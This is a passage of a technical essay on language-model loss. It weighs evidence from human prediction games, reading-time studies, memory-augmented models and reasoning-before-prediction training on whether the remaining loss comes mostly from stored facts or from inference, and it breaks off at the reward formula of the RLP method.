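In 1996, Kontoyiannis asked why people were so much more efficient than machines at estimating the entropy of text. By 2022, machines had the advantage. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* describes two online games that used extracts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

In one game, 60 players guessed the next token of a passage and saw the right answer before moving on. The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group, and they were paid 30 dollars an hour. They got 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3, scored higher than every player.

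The other game tried to measure human loss. Each of 54 players read the start of a text and saw two tokens, the one that actually came next and one that GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) had generated. The player then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent, that the first token was the right one. Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives token x, and y is the right token,

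h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, including y. Suppose a player considers the right token twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as two others, and rules out the rest. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2, so the right token has a probability of one half and the loss is 1 bit. Nobody could compare 50,000 tokens, so the researchers used a sample of alternatives that GPT-2 small considered likely and corrected for the way they had chosen them. They also pooled the answers as if all players had the same expectations.

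People did worse than GPT-2 small in this game too, but the evidence is weaker. It covers only 120 tokens, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and anyone who answers 90 per cent when they should answer 99 gets a higher loss. The paper concludes that human perplexity is probably high but does not claim a precise value.

The older estimates allow a rough check. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* gives the perplexity of three models on the Pile. The table converts all figures at 4.2 characters per token, the ratio in Kaplan and colleagues' web corpus.

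| Predictor | Bits per character | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| People, by Gwern's figure | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| People, from Shannon's guesses and Mahoney's correction | 1.04 | 4.4 |
| People, betting as a committee | 1.25 | 5.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 1.16 | 4.9 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.99 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.87 | 3.6 |

People predict text better than a model with 6 billion parameters according to Gwern's figure, but slightly worse than one with 125 million according to the betting figure. The table can't establish how people rank against the models, because the texts and alphabets differ and the smallest model's perplexity is uncertain by more than a third. The guessing game is better evidence because people and models predicted the same text, and its result agrees with the betting figure.

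### What the models' lead consists of

None of these small models could reason nearly as well as a person, so most of their lead must come from something other than reasoning. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* points out that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all of them. It therefore helps to know how often people write "big" instead of "large", how common each surname is and how web pages lay out their headings. Predicting some tokens also takes more general knowledge than anyone can remember.

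Suppose that in a 1,000-token passage, people reason better than the model on 40 tokens and save 5 bits on each, for a total of 200 bits. The model saves half a bit on each of the other 960, for a total of 480 bits. Its total loss is then 280 bits lower, even though it predicts worse than people on every token that requires reasoning. A model that reasons worse than people can have a lower loss only if it saves more bits elsewhere than people save by reasoning. Human-level loss is therefore not evidence of human-level understanding, and much of what models had learned by the time they reached it was not reasoning.

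But the model has already removed the 480 bits of loss. The 200 bits that remain could be most of what a larger model still has to gain. The experiment therefore counts against human prediction as a target, but it doesn't show that the last bits are mostly detail.

A common reply is that the players were beginners, and that beating beginners does not make a model superhuman. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and still scored only 26 to 32 per cent. But five hours is far less practice than a model gets from training on billions of tokens. Players also had to guess where the tokenizer would cut a word. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, which make up 62 per cent of the text, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. However, this filter also removed many rare names, which models may have been better at predicting. The researchers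 think some people could beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but consider it very unlikely that anyone could beat much larger models.

This reply weakens the claim that small models are superhuman, but it doesn't show that lower loss reflects better understanding. If models predict text better than people because of practice with tokens and probabilities, then lower loss in this range comes partly from skills that have even less to do with reasoning than factual knowledge does.

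Another reply is that the average hides the few tokens where people still did better. The best-known figures for such tokens come from LAMBADA, a test of guessing a single word that depends on a broad context. OpenAI reported a perplexity of about 1 to 2 for people and 3 for GPT-3 when it was given no examples. In bits, that is at most 1 for people and about 1.6 for GPT-3. But OpenAI cited no source for the human figure, and *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* suggests that it was an educated guess. People were plausibly better at the tokens that need thought, but very few measurements support the claim.

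### Reading times

Reading times give evidence about individual words without asking anyone for a probability. People spend longer on words they don't expect, and according to surprisal theory the effort of reading a word grows with its surprisal. Researchers predict reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and position, then add a language model's surprisal and see how much the prediction improves. The studies in English used four collections of data:

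| Corpus | Text | Readers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 10 stories | 181 | 10,245 |
| Dundee | 67 newspaper editorials | 10 | 51,501 |
| GECO | A detective novel | 14 | 56,441 |
| Provo | 55 short passages | 84 | 2,746 |

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on reading times from Natural Stories and Dundee. Within each family, predictions of reading times worsened as models grew, even though the larger models predicted the text better.

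To find the words responsible, Oh and Schuler grouped them by grammatical category and other properties and looked for the groups where the error grew fastest as the models improved. Named entities, such as people and places, ranked near the top in both corpora and all three model families. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, so its surprisal predicts a shorter reading time than people need. Other nouns and adjectives showed a similar pattern. On these groups, the largest model's surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, which means it gave the right word more than four times the probability. The difference was less than 1 bit on modal verbs such as "might".

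Oh and Schuler cite evidence that names take longer to process than common nouns because they bring back associations. A reader can fully expect "Presley" and still pause over it, so slow reading doesn't prove that the reader failed to predict the name. The drop of more than 2 bits on nouns and adjectives is better evidence about scaling, because it doesn't depend on how people read. It fits the view that larger models gain mostly from stored facts and phrases, but predicting a noun can also require inference, as with the culprit's name at the end of a detective story.

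Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) offer a simpler explanation in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*. They added two corpora, GECO and Provo, and eight Pythia models, then divided the words of each corpus into fifths by frequency. On all four corpora, the misfit grew fastest with model size on the rarest fifth. The surprisal of large and small models also differed most on those words. Since rare words include many names, nouns and adjectives, frequency accounts for much of the earlier result.

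Saved versions of the Pythia models show that this difference arises after the first 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Until then, surprisal hardly depended on model size, and learning rarer words improved the fit to reading times. Afterward, the larger models continued to improve on rare words more than the smaller ones did, and the fit worsened. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that models learn rare tokens late.

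Oh and colleagues also tested why larger models predict rare words so well. They limited the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens and measured how much the surprisal of those words rose. It rose more for larger models, which shows that they had relied more on distant context. But larger models still had lower surprisal when they could see only nine tokens, so they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words. Their advantage with short contexts probably comes largely from familiar names and phrases. It is harder to tell how they use distant context, because a model might be copying a name from an earlier paragraph or working out which character the passage is about.

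### Evidence from Chinese

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, found the same pattern in only some of their data. They trained five models on 30 billion tokens of Chinese and compared them with the eye movements of people reading a detective novel (GECO-CN), news reports (HKP) and encyclopaedia-style passages (MECO). The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time, measured by the gain in log-likelihood late in training. Higher numbers mean a better fit, but the gain also depends on the amount of data, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

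| Corpus | Readers | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | 30 | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| HKP | 98 | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| MECO | 39 | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models fitted the novel better throughout. For news, a middle-sized model best fitted total reading time, while the fit to the first glance at a word fell by 42 per cent between the smallest and largest models. For the encyclopaedia-style passages, the largest model fitted worst by far. Genre alone can't explain why the novel was different, because Oh and colleagues found that larger models fitted worse on a detective novel in English.

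One proposed but incomplete explanation is that reading times follow simple statistics about which words occur together, and that models drift away from these as they learn more complex patterns. In the news and encyclopaedia data, the fit did decline as the models' surprisal became less like that of a model that uses only three-token sequences. But for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this similarity fell by the same amount on the novel as on the news, while the fit dropped from its peak by at most 3 per cent on the novel and by 24 to 41 per cent on the news. Memorisation of the test texts does not explain the decline either, since Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models still fitted worse after researchers had carefully filtered such texts out of the training data.

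Even where larger models consistently fit reading times worse, the reading times show only where readers have more difficulty with a word than the models' predictions suggest. They don't show how much of the remaining loss comes from facts and how much from inference. Suppose neither a reader nor a model has inferred who committed a murder. The culprit's name is then unexpected for both, and surprisal can predict the reading time well. A stranger's phone number would also be unexpected for both, but better inference could reduce the model's loss only on the name.

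## Experiments that take factual knowledge out of the model

An experiment can in principle separate facts from inference, which reading times cannot do. Researchers give a model the facts it needs from an outside store, so that it no longer has to memorise them, and measure how far its loss falls. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token without the store and 2.2 with it, and scores the same on tests of reasoning either way. Then 0.3 nats per token of its loss came from facts it had failed to learn, and that loss could be removed without better reasoning.

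This conclusion holds only if the store supplies facts and nothing else that helps prediction, such as the usual vocabulary and layout of football reports. The rest of the model must also work as it did before. A network that no longer has to memorise facts may get better at something else, and part of the fall in loss would then come from that improvement.

### Models that look facts up

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) trained models to query a database. Each entry links an entity and a relation to a value, for example Napoleon and "birth date" to 15 August 1769. The researchers used GPT-4o to mark such facts in 1,000 documents and a smaller model to discard the most surprising tenth of the marks. They then trained another model on the remaining marks to annotate the whole training corpus, about 3 billion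 tokens of Wikipedia. The resulting database has 54.6 million entries, about one for every 55 tokens.

In the annotated corpus, a lookup comes just before each fact. "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query for Napoleon's birth date, the date from the database, and then the same date again as part of the original sentence. The training loss covers the query and the sentence but not the database value. Because the model can copy the date from the lookup, memorising it would reduce the loss very little. When the model generates text, it writes the query and a program inserts the answer.

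The lookups make the text longer, which complicates any comparison with an ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate perplexity in three ways:

- In the static count, the model receives the correct queries and values, and only the original text contributes to the loss.
- In the dynamic count, it writes its own queries and receives whatever the database returns, right or wrong. Again, only the original text contributes.
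- In the normalised count, it receives the correct values but has to predict the queries. Their surprisal is added to that of the text, and the sum is spread over the tokens of the original text.

The table compares each model with a standard model of the same size, trained on the same articles without lookups. The figures in brackets are the reductions in loss, in nats per token.

| Design and parameters | Standard | Dynamic | Normalised | Static |
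|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 14.1 | 11.8 (0.18) | 10.8 (0.27) | 9.1 (0.44) |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 12.2 | 9.9 (0.21) | 9.2 (0.28) | 7.9 (0.43) |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 8.5 | 6.7 (0.24) | 6.7 (0.24) | 5.8 (0.38) |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 7.7 | 6.3 (0.20) | 6.1 (0.23) | 5.2 (0.39) |

The three counts differ in what information they supply to the model instead of requiring it to predict. After "He was born", a biographer might go on to a date, a place or the name of a parent. That choice is largely noise, while the date is a stored fact. The static count supplies both, because the query reveals which kind of detail comes next, so it overstates the loss from facts. The normalised count requires the model to predict the choice and to match the annotator's wording. But both counts appear to take their values from annotations of the held-out article itself, so a detail that no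 other text contains would count as something the model could have looked up.

The dynamic count comes closest to measuring stored facts, because its database contains only what the training corpus contains. By this count, lookups remove between 7 and 11 per cent of the standard models' loss. Failed lookups bias this figure downward, but the evaluation also places lookups wherever the annotated article has them, which biases the figure upward by revealing that a fact is about to appear. The reduction is plausible in size, because with one lookup every 55 tokens, 0.20 nats per token comes to about 16 bits per lookup, roughly the information needed to pick one day out of two centuries.

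Adding lookups helped more than making the network much larger. With lookups, the 176-million-parameter model had a lower perplexity than the standard model with 382 million, and the 124-million-parameter model did better than the standard one with 355 million. This supports the view that a lot of a small model's loss on Wikipedia comes from facts it hasn't stored.

The same table also gives evidence that larger models don't mainly gain facts, because they keep their advantage when every model receives the facts. Going from 124 to 355 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.14 nats in both the standard models and the static count. Going from 176 to 382 million lowers it by 0.10 and 0.11 nats, respectively. So the larger models must have gained mostly from something outside the database, which could be style, set phrases, broader knowledge or inference.

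This may not hold for models large enough to store many more facts. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of statements in model-written biographies that a trusted source supported. It was about 10 per cent for the smaller standard models and 14 per cent for the larger ones, so all of them stored few facts. The 382-million-parameter model reached 32 per cent with lookups, close to the 34 per cent of a Llama 2 model 18 times its size, but fell to 13 per cent with the database switched off.

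Scores on general language tests hardly changed. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), lists results on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science. The average went from 36.3 to 37.0 per cent for the smallest model and from 37.7 to 37.8 for the largest. Guessing would score 30.7, so these models had little ability to gain or lose. Lookups did no obvious harm, but the scores are weak evidence that reasoning stayed the same.

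*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and Godey, 2026), a follow-up, replaces the fixed triplets with free-form pieces of text, which removes the restriction to Wikipedia. Perplexity also improved on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so the benefit extends beyond encyclopaedia articles. However, educational pages, like encyclopaedia articles, are likely to contain more facts than forums or fiction.

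### Memories fetched by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues keep the extra knowledge in parameters instead of a readable database. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this for two more levels. Each cluster at the levels in use has its own block of parameters. When the model processes a document, it loads the blocks for the document's clusters, from the broadest to the most specific, and adds them to its ordinary network. A model with 160 million parameters loads 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion.

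Some of the benefit could come from the added parameters alone, so Pouransari and colleagues also trained a control, a generic memory of the same size that the model uses for every document. They compared the two kinds of memory on English Wikipedia and on 13 tests. They divided the tests into two groups using GPT-4's ratings of how much specialised knowledge each one requires.

| Parameters without memory | Wikipedia perplexity | Fall in loss (nats) | Common-knowledge tests | Specific-knowledge tests |
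|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 16.7 → 14.2 | 0.16 | 47.9 → 48.7% | 35.7 → 40.3% |
| 410 million | 13.8 → 12.4 | 0.11 | 55.5 → 56.1% | 41.8 → 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 11.0 → 10.2 | 0.08 | 64.4 → 64.5% | 51.3 → 54.9% |

In each cell, the first figure is for the generic memory and the second for the fetched one. Specific-knowledge scores rise by about 4 points and common-knowledge scores by less than 1, as expected if the memories mainly supply facts. The effect is largest for rare facts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic numbers for the elements mentioned least in the training text 17 per cent of the time without memory and 83 per cent with it.

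The Wikipedia test chooses memories by looking at the whole article, including the part the model has yet to predict, but this leaks too little information to explain the result. The models in the table use three levels, with 4,096 clusters at the lowest, so the choice reveals at most log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, about each article. An average article has 723 tokens, so the leak is at most 0.012 nats per token, a sixth of the smallest fall in the table.

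A more serious problem is that a topic has its own style as well as its own facts. A block that the model loads only for football reports can learn how such reports usually begin, or how often they use the word "equaliser". The test results suggest that this matters, because fetched memories raised scores on the missing-word test LAMBADA by 2.7, 3.6 and 1.1 points at the three model sizes, even though it is one of the common-knowledge tests. Some of the fall in loss on Wikipedia may also come from familiarity with the genre.

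The benefit of fetched memory halves between the smallest and the largest model, which suggests that larger networks already store some of what it supplies. Most of the benefit of size remains, though. Going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters reduces the loss by 0.42 nats with generic memory and by 0.33 with fetched memory. Specific-knowledge scores rise with size almost as much with fetched memory as without it, so the memories clearly leave many facts for the larger network to supply, and some of the 0.33 nats must come from those facts.

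### Lower loss without better answers

Another kind of memory works with a finished model and needs no further training. *Generalization through Memorization* is the 2019 paper that introduced nearest-neighbour language models. At every token, such a model searches a large store of text for passages that resemble the current one and notes which token came next in each. It then mixes these results with its own prediction:

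p = λ × p_store + (1 − λ) × p_model

If the network gives the right word a probability of 0.10, the store gives it 0.50, and λ is 0.2, the mixture gives it 0.18. The word's surprisal drops from 3.3 to 2.5 bits.

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added two such stores to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One contained 610 million tokens, mainly from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other contained 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The table gives perplexity per word on text of the same kind as each store. It also gives the models' scores with the mathematics store on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems.

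| Model | Wikipedia perplexity | Mathematics perplexity | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.63 → 9.74 | 7.90 → 7.23 | 14.8 → 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.70 → 9.32 | 5.36 → 5.22 | 45.7 → 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.72 → 9.29 | 5.64 → 5.59 | 36.3 → 36.6% |

This is the clearest case of a lower loss without better reasoning. With the store, Llama 2 predicted the text of mathematics textbooks noticeably better but was slightly worse at solving mathematics problems. Geng and colleagues attribute Mistral's small gain to randomness, since the store hardly changed that model's predictions.

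The design makes this result almost inevitable, because the store changes the probabilities only after the network has finished its calculation, so the network can't use retrieved facts in its reasoning. The experiment shows that loss on mathematical text can fall without any improvement in mathematics, but we can't tell from it how much of the fall in ordinary training happens without such improvement.

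It also doesn't show that the lost surprisal came from facts. With the general store, all three models did slightly worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. On Natural Questions, where the questions ask for single facts, two did slightly worse and one slightly better. If the store had mostly supplied missing facts, these scores should have risen. The store may instead have helped with the wording and layout of Wikipedia articles, or the searches may have failed because a question looks so different from the article that answers it.

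To test the effect of perfect searches, Geng and colleagues made sure that the retrieved passages always included the right answer. The perplexity of Llama 3's answers on HotpotQA fell from 158 to 8, a reduction of 4.3 bits per word, but its accuracy rose only from 25 to 50 per cent. In ordinary searches, the model sometimes failed to combine facts that were in the store. For example, a question about an actor who had starred in one television series and appeared as a guest in another retrieved only actors from the first.

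### When memory frees the network

Nearest-neighbour models leave the network unchanged, whereas a model trained with a memory from the start can use its own parameters differently. Pouransari and colleagues tested both arrangements with their 160-million-parameter model. Fetched memory had an advantage over generic memory of 0.09 nats when they froze the network and trained only the memories, and 0.16 nats when they trained both together. The difference could mean that the network learned to use the memories better, that it relied on them for some of what its own parameters would otherwise do, or both.

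After training with the memory bank, the 410-million-parameter model scored 55.5 per cent on the common-knowledge tests using only the generic memory. A model trained on as much text without memories scored 53.2 per cent, although the two had the same perplexity on Wikipedia. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that moving rare facts into the bank left the network freer to learn common knowledge. But the generic memory also adds 50 million parameters, which may account for some of the difference.

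The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a similar idea at a larger scale in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which describes Engram, a large table of learned vectors that the network looks up entries in as it processes text. The Engram model has 27 billion parameters, as does the model it is compared with, and was trained on 262 billion tokens. When the two had the same pretraining loss, the Engram model did substantially better on tests that require finding information in long texts. It reportedly did better on reasoning tests too.

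If adding a memory also improves reasoning, the fall in loss is harder to interpret. A transformer processes text in a fixed number of layers. If the early layers aren't needed to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, they may be available to process the meaning of the sentence, leaving more layers for inference. Suppose the memory directly lowers the loss by 0.10 nats on names and facts, and the freed layers lower it by another 0.05 on inference. Attributing the whole 0.15 to facts would overstate their share by 50%.

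The argument for detail also assumes that a model can learn more facts without changing how well it reasons. If facts and reasoning use the same layers and parameters, storing facts leaves less capacity for reasoning. Supplying the facts from elsewhere could then improve reasoning, even though the facts are not themselves reasoning. This would support Karpathy's proposal to remove memory from models. It would also mean that storing facts indirectly causes part of the loss from poor inference.

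### What it costs to store a fact

Whether a model benefits from storing a fact depends on how much space the fact takes and how often it recurs. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter in total. The second figure is higher partly because it counts any memorised data, including random strings, not just facts the model can use to answer questions.

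A fact that needs 50 bits to store, such as a person's full date and place of birth together with a parent's name, occupies about 25 parameters by the lower estimate. A model that hasn't stored the fact and can't guess any of it incurs 50 bits of loss each time a text states it. Storing the fact therefore reduces total loss by up to 50,000 bits if it recurs 1,000 times, but if it never recurs, storing it doesn't reduce loss on held-out text, however much it lowers training loss.

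The table applies the same calculation to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It shows what it would take to reduce the model's loss by 0.1 bits per token (0.07 nats) through storing 50-bit facts.

| Times each fact recurs in the corpus | Facts needed | Parameters at 2 bits each | Share of Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 million | 70 million | 0.1% |
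| 10 | 280 million | 7 billion | 10% |

Chinchilla has ample room for the common facts, so those that still add to its loss are probably much rarer. It might even have room for 280 million rare ones, but they may appear too seldom for it to learn them. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, whose work Zhao and colleagues cite, a model may need to see a fact at least a few hundred times to learn it properly. It would therefore miss most of the possible reduction in loss on a fact that recurs ten times, while a database can store the fact after a single reading.

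This helps explain why lookups were so effective in small models. At 50 bits each, the 54.6 million entries in the Wikipedia database would take about 1.4 billion parameters to store, several times as many as the largest of those models had.

### How much of the reducible loss is fact

None of these experiments measures reducible loss directly, since that would require knowing the entropy of Wikipedia. We can estimate it roughly with the Chinchilla formula and its published constants, counting repeated passes over the same text as new text. The table compares the measured drops in loss with these estimates. It uses the dynamic count for the limited-memory model and the gain over generic memory for the others.

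| Model | Estimated reducible loss (nats) | Fall with memory (nats) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory, 382 million | 1.00 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Hierarchical memory, 160 million | 0.80 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Hierarchical memory, 410 million | 0.62 | 0.11 | 17% |
| Hierarchical memory, 1.4 billion | 0.46 | 0.08 | 17% |

In two quite different designs, what the memory supplies accounts for an estimated fifth of the reducible loss. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the formula for reducible loss comes from different text and a different tokenizer. If the true reducible loss on Wikipedia is half the estimate, the shares double.

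The true share of facts could also be larger because the memories are incomplete. The database of Zhao and colleagues contains only facts that fit the triplet form, so it leaves out the plot of a novel or the course of a battle. Perplexity kept falling as they added more of the triplets. On the other hand, topic memories supply style as well as facts, and Wikipedia contains far more names and dates than most writing. The same designs would probably save less on forum posts or computer code.

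The remaining four fifths include misjudged word choices, style, set phrases and every fact missing from the memories, so they can't all be attributed to inference. The models whose share was measured are also all small. The largest has a reducible loss of nearly half a nat by this estimate, about twice Chinchilla's, so its errors may differ in kind from those behind the last bits of a much better model's loss. An experiment on those bits would have to add a memory to a large model, test it on ordinary web text, and measure the drop in loss separately for stored facts and for tokens that need inference.

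## Experiments that let the model reason before it predicts

Unlike the memory experiments, which give a model facts, these experiments let it reason without adding to its knowledge. Before each prediction, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a thought, and then predicts the next token from both the text and the thought. If much of the remaining loss comes from failures of inference, this should lower the loss on ordinary text, especially on hard tokens.

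A thought contains no new information about the text, because the model writes it from the context and its own parameters. As Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) note in *Quiet-STaR*, a model that predicted perfectly would gain nothing from thoughts. Thoughts can therefore lower only the reducible loss. They don't help the model predict a stranger's phone number, but they can break a hard prediction into easy steps. A network that can't work out in a single pass when Marie Curie turned forty may do so if it first writes down her year of birth. The test doesn't measure inference that the network already does without writing, but that inference has already lowered the loss.

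### Short thoughts after every token

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to write a thought of roughly a dozen tokens after every token of a text. The model predicts the next token both with and without the thought, and a small added network sets how much weight each prediction gets. The model writes several thoughts at each position, and training reinforces those that make the next few tokens of the real text more probable than the others do.

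Most of the training text came from OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. On average, thoughts hardly improved the model's predictions, because they helped a lot on a small share of hard tokens but made no difference to most tokens. Gwern's argument predicts this pattern, but it also requires the total improvement to be large. If thoughts reduce the loss by 1 bit on 2 per cent of tokens, the mean loss falls by only 0.02 bits, whereas Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.36 bits.

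Hard tokens can also appear to benefit without any reasoning. Suppose thoughts only make the model less confident. Lowering the probability of a correct token from 90 to 80 per cent adds 0.17 bits of loss, while raising another from 1 to 2 per cent removes 1 bit. If "hard" means that the model's loss was high without the thought, predictions of hard tokens will improve and those of easy tokens will get slightly worse. A fairer comparison sorts tokens by how uncertain the model's prediction was, measured without using the correct token.

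The thoughts that helped often seem to have recalled something. Zelikman and colleagues found them most useful where the model needed relevant information, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In one example, the text is about to explain how to make magnesium nitride. In its thought, the model starts to write out the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen, which makes it easier to predict that the text will mention heating the metal. Here the model is mostly retrieving a stored fact by writing it down. In another example, the thought is little more than a draft of the next phrase, since it contains the words "the more difficult" just before the text says "trickiest".

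The model's test scores rose much more clearly than its average prediction improved, although it had no training on the tests themselves:

| Training text | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| C4, general web pages | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

These results support the idea that saving a few particular bits can matter a great deal, but not that such bits make up most of the remaining loss. The smaller gains on C4 suggest that general web text offers less practice in reasoning than technical text.

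A follow-up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), adds a final training stage in which the model goes back to predicting without thoughts. Any improvement that remains after this stage must be in the network itself, and would show that training with written reasoning can improve a model's single-pass predictions.

### A reward for naming the right token

A dozen tokens leave little room for reasoning, but *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allowed about 8,000 for each prediction. The experiment started with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason at length. Eight times for each position, the model reads the beginning of a text, writes a thought and predicts what comes next. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then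 makes the thoughts that led to correct predictions more likely.

The corpus was OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Because many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, Dong and colleagues trained the model only on tokens where a smaller model was uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. In the test, tokens with an entropy above 0.5 counted as easy, above 1.0 as medium and above 1.5 as hard. If the unit is the nat, a choice between two tokens at 80 and 20 per cent has an entropy of 0.5, and a choice among four or five equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 1.5. Even the "easy" group therefore excludes every token for which the smaller model gave one option nearly all the probability.

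*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on the same corpus. The table shows how often R1-Distill-Qwen-14B predicted the right token in each study.

| Study | Way of predicting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| | Reasoning, untrained | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| | Reasoning, after Reinforcement Pre-Training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |
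| Tian and colleagues | Directly | 42.0% | 31.7% | 19.6% |
| | Reasoning, untrained | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| | Reasoning, after Reinforcement Pre-Training | 48.7% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

In models not trained for this task, reasoning made predictions far worse at every level of difficulty. The same happened with a newer model, Qwen3-14B, whose average score fell from 35.8 to 6.0 per cent. The models probably did not do the task as set. They had learned to solve problems for a user, and here they had to name an exact fragment of text, including any space in front of it. Bad reasoning alone can't explain so large a drop, since a model could ignore its reasoning and give the answer it would have given directly. Dong and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the instructions could move the score between 3 and 6 per cent. With the best wording, at least one of eight attempts was right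 19 per cent of the time. The drop shows that skill at solving problems doesn't automatically carry over to predicting text, but it is weak evidence about how much inference the text requires.

In the study by Dong and colleagues, reasoning after training was 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than direct prediction in each group. This made the model about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model predicting directly. Relative to the original accuracy, the gain rose from 8 per cent on the easy group to 16 per cent on the hard group, as expected if the argument for reasoning is right.

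Tian and colleagues write that Reinforcement Pre-Training "does not substantially outperform the base model", but in their own figures it averages 35.9 per cent and its base model averages 31.1. It only ties with Qwen3-14B, which is a different and stronger model. The two studies therefore agree more on this point than the criticism suggests.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

The trained model was trained on OmniMATH and the comparison model was not, so the trained model may have learned how such solutions are usually worded as well as how to reason about them. A fair comparison requires a second model given ordinary next-token training on the same problems.

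Tian and colleagues provide part of this comparison. Their own method, RMT, limits the length of thoughts and moves gradually from easier to harder tokens. It also trains the model on ordinary next-token prediction for all the tokens it doesn't reason about. They removed this ordinary training to see how much it contributed. The table gives average accuracy over the three groups.

| Base model | Direct prediction | RMT without ordinary training | Full RMT |
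|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 31.1% | 33.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |

Without ordinary training, 83 per cent of the gain disappears for one model and 72 per cent for the other. Ordinary training on worked solutions teaches notation, layout and stock phrases as well as mathematics, so much of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. How much is hard to estimate, because no version had ordinary training alone. Some of the test groups may also contain only a few dozen tokens, since scores such as 76.92, 62.50 and 27.27 per cent equal 10/13, 5/8 and 3/11.

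Selecting tokens the model is uncertain about does not ensure that predicting them requires inference. One example in *Reinforcement Mid-Training* is a problem about six students leaving a row of seats. The solution introduces the probability p and breaks off after the words "is the". The next token is "probability", which the RMT model predicts correctly. The model trained by Reinforcement Pre-Training generates 1,376 tokens of reasoning and answers "same". Neither answer requires working anything out about the students, and a different writer could easily have written "same". In an example from Dong and colleagues, the model has to continue a lesson on vectors after "go over some". It weighs up "examples", "steps" and "methods" by recalling what teaching materials usually contain, which involves almost no mathematics.

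Higher accuracy does not guarantee a lower loss. Suppose three continuations are equally likely. A model that gives each of them a third of the probability is right a third of the time and has a loss of 1.58 bits. Another model reasons its way to one of the three and gives it 90 per cent, leaving 5 per cent for each of the others. It is also right a third of the time, but its average loss is 2.93 bits. A reward for right answers does not penalize this overconfidence, so a model could gain a few points of accuracy while its loss rises.

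### A reward for the loss that a thought saves

The method of Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoids this problem because its reward is itself a difference in loss. If x is the token that actually comes next and c is the thought, the reward is

r(c) = ln p(x | context, c) − ln p̄(x | context)

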